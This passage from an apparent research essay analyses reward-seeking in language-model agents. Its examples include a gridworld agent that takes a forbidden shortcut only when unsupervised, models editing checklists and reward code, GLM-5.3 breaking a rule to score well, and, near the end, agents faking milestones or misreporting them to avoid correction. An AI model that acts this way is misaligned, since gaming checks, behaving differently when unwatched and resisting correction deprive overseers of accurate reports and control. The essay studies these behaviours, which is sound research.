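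The training may also have been too short for the incentive to have a visible effect. It lasted 120 steps, while the ordinary agents in the MONA experiment typically filled their tests with copies of one trivial case only after about 500. Imitating Gemini's rubrics may have made trivial criteria rare at the start, which would weaken the push towards them. The result shows that a model can train on its own criteria for a while without making them trivial, even though trivial criteria would raise its reward.

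### Rewards that training never finds

Çağatan and Zhao also used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on their text versions of the gridworlds. This lets us compare what the models learned with what the reward function favoured. Before training, all four scored close to the minimum.

Island Navigation is the clearest case of training failing to find the best policy. The agent loses 1 point of reward for every step and should walk to a goal without entering the water, which ends the episode. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which they seemed to mistake for the goal. Ending the episode quickly lost them less reward than wandering, so GRPO reinforced the attempts that ended soonest. Reaching the goal would have earned far more, but the models did not take that route, so training could not reinforce it. In one run, the largest model learned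 to reach the goal.

In Boat Race, the trained models stepped on and off a single arrow tile, as GPT-5-mini had done without this training. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached an observed reward of about 22 and an intended reward near 0. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models settled on this loop before they tried a full lap. But the models may have lost little reward by doing so. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps without any training on the task, received an observed reward of only 24.07, so even an ideal reward maximizer would have only slightly preferred laps.

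In the Absent Supervisor environment, the agent can take a shortcut that the designer never wants it to take, but it loses reward for doing so only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, earning an observed reward of 28.09 and an intended reward of 13.39. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with similar results, at about 25 observed and 10 intended. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 observed and 25 intended.

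The larger model had probably learned to take the long way under supervision and the shortcut otherwise, as an ideal reward maximizer would, although Çağatan and Zhao describe its result as the same failure on a smaller scale. Its observed reward of 40 is about the highest possible, and it could hardly have reached that if it incurred the penalty whenever the supervisor was there. If so, only the larger model fully followed the incentive. The evidence for this is thin, because the researchers stopped the larger model's training early due to its cost.

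They also tried to make the models explore more. On Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation, giving separate credit to each step made no difference. Prompting the models to consider unexplored areas only delayed their use of the shortcut in Absent Supervisor, and a longer record of past moves did not help. A small bonus for varied output changed little, and a larger one made the output incoherent.

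Self-set milestones can fail in the same way. If a coding agent always sets "open the file" as its first milestone, removing the milestone reward removes the incentive to choose easy milestones, but training can't reinforce a more demanding one until the agent writes it, perhaps because it has seen examples.

### From altered checklists to reward code

A harder test of whether a model seeks reward is to see if it will do so through an action it has never practised. For such a test, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained language models on tasks that the models could game in increasingly serious ways (*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, 2024). An early task rewarded agreement with a user's political views. In a later one, the model could alter a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete, much as an agent might falsely mark its own milestones as reached.

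The researchers then gave the models a new task in which they could edit the code that computed their reward. Models trained on the whole series sometimes did so, though in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Training them not to game the early tasks made reward tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

Learning to flatter users does not by itself teach a model to rewrite a reward function, so the model must have learned something more general. But a model whose goal was simply to get reward would have edited the code far more often, since it could do so in every trial. The low rate fits Turner's expectation that reward does not become the main goal.

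Newer models cheat more readily, though often by gaming the task. In 2025 the evaluation organization METR reported that recent models exploited bugs in scoring code and subverted the set-up of their tasks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a simpler case. In a test of instruction-following, the security company Irregular forbade GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu AI, to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced memorized code word for word and used it to reach correct answers.

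GLM-5.3 broke a rule but did not tamper with the scoring, so this is gaming. The behavior is compatible with either view of reward, since the model might have cared about the score, or training might have taught it to use whatever leads to a correct answer. Irregular warns that training on such answers and checking only whether they are correct will also reinforce the rule-breaking.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

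To separate the two explanations, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed a model's beliefs about what earns reward (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). They define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, and do not ask whether the model values reward for its own sake or as a means to another end.

In one experiment, researchers train two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles, papers and textbooks. The first copy's documents imply that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents imply the reverse. Both copies then write code. If the first uses list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the "grader gap" is 30 percentage points. A model that followed the user instead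 of the grader would have a negative gap, and one that kept the same coding habits whichever documents it was trained on would have a gap near zero.

The opposing preference is necessary because a model that reads only that graders like list comprehensions might infer that users like them too. The researchers also replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law.

They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed small, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

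The same happened in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy of the model believed that graders reward finishing no matter what, and the other believed that they reward honesty. Whether the model kept its promise depended much more on this belief late in training than it had earlier.

To check the method, the researchers measured gpt-oss-120b before and after another organization, Redwood Research, trained it to exploit its rewards. Its gap on list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points. A second model, which Redwood thought had learned this behavior less thoroughly, changed much less.

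Habit alone cannot explain these results, since the two copies differed only in what they had read. Turner's stronger claim may still be true. A program with list comprehensions still does its job, so a model that follows the grader's style preferences has not given up the task for the sake of reward. The o3 versions also had not yet gone through safety training, which might reduce the gap or only hide it.

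The method would suit self-set milestones well. One copy of a coding agent could read that graders reward safe milestones while users want ambitious ones, and the other could read that graders reward ambitious milestones while users want safe ones. If the first copy set safe milestones such as "open the file" more often, the agent would be responding to what it believed about the milestone reward.

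### Drawn to the easier subgoal without a reward

An agent that writes easy milestones is not necessarily doing so for the reward. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference in models that they neither rewarded for milestones nor trained further. They tested six models that choose among listed actions and give each a probability. Three are products built for such choices, and three are general language models.

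The models carried out household tasks in ALFWorld. Some tasks had two subgoals that could be completed in either order, such as putting two pencils in a drawer, while others had a fixed order, such as heating a mug before putting it on a table. One of the models, JEV, completed 70.8% of the tasks with independent subgoals but only 14.7% of those with a fixed order. In many failures, the agent put the mug on the table without heating it.

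To find out why, Liu and colleagues collected 116 situations in which one action would achieve the easier subgoal too early. They asked each model to choose an action under the full goal, "put a heated mug on the side table", and again under the goal "heat a mug". Everything else stayed the same. These are JEV's probabilities:

| Goal | Actions towards heating the mug | Putting the mug down | Other actions |
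|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the mug and put it on the table | 14.6% | 63.8% | 21.6% |
| Heat the mug | 77.6% | 2.5% | 19.9% |

All six models shifted in this direction. JEV could evidently identify the right step, but it chose the easier subgoal instead. A reminder to consider dependencies among the requirements changed success rates by −2.8 to +5.2 percentage points. Adding a worked example about a mug helped some models more, raising one model's success rate from 41.7% to 58.3%, but it slightly lowered the best model's rate.

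The essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes having knowledge of a consequence from that knowledge affecting the choice of action, and calls the second "consequence salience". JEV seems to have had the knowledge without it affecting its choice. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the three general models, so models that reason before acting may make this mistake less often.

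Unlike an easy milestone, putting down the mug is something the task really requires, though only later. Still, a coding agent might write "open the file" as a milestone for the same kind of reason, because the step is close at hand and the benefit of a test comes later, and not because of milestone reward. A designer can check by training the same agent at several values of $\lambda$. If the agent writes the easy milestone 70% of the time at both $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, the reward is not the cause. If the share rises only when $\lambda$ is above 0.5, the agent is behaving as the theory predicts.

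The two causes also need different remedies. Removing the milestone reward does not help an agent that plans badly. Liu and colleagues had more success when JEV scored actions after the episode, with access to the whole attempt. They used these scores as extra reward for a small model, which raised its success rate on ALFWorld from 72.8% with outcome reward alone to 82.9%. On the tasks with a fixed order, the small model reached 86.8%, although JEV itself had completed only 14.7% of them.

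JEV's scores helped when the question was whether an action had contributed to the goal. The small model reached only 69.3% when the question was whether the task would succeed. The answer to that question is the same for every action in a finished attempt, so JEV's scores hardly distinguished useful actions from useless ones.

### Models that anticipate their own training

A TI-considering agent needs even more foresight, because it predicts how a new reward function would change its later actions. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports reasoning of this kind in transcripts of ordinary tests. GLM-5.3's reasoning occasionally included the possibility that developers might train on its output and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. In some cases it also included the question of what kind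 of agent it wanted to be. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and it occurred in tasks that did not mention training.

Højmark and Newman call this "update-aware reasoning". Their best guess is that it grew out of reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about oversight during reinforcement learning. Researchers at OpenAI saw such reasoning in their own models by the end of capabilities training. The reasoning was sometimes so involved that the researchers could not tell whether the model thought it was in training. It could also be wrong, as when a model recognized a safety test but concluded that the test rewarded obeying dangerous instructions.

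GLM-5.3 only partly resembles a TI-considering agent. In the theory, the reward function changes during an episode and the agent compares the values of all its options. GLM-5.3 thought about changes that would be made to its weights after the episode, and only some of the time. What a model writes in its reasoning may also differ from what determines its actions. The transcripts show that a current model can anticipate changes to its weights without being prompted to, but not how often this affects its actions.

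Even occasional reasoning of this kind weakens the assumption, behind several arguments about milestones, that an agent cares only about its current attempt.

Foresight about training could also lead an agent to set better milestones. At $\lambda = 0.6$, "open the file" gets more reward than the demanding milestone. A coding agent that cared about repairs might foresee that this reward would train it to repair fewer bugs, and so refuse the easy milestone. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that a model could preserve bad goals in the same way. For example, an agent that preferred easy milestones could write demanding ones during training only to avoid correction.

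Turner's 2022 essay anticipated this kind of reasoning. Turner argued that an intelligent AI that cared about putting away rubbish would not press its reward button, because doing so would train it to care about something else. But a footnote includes Quintin Pope's remark that the AI would probably want control over the button to keep its values from changing. Such an AI would have a motive to tamper with its reward even though it did not care about reward. A coding agent with this motive might falsely report that it had reached its milestone, whatever the size of $\lambda$, to keep training from changing how it works.
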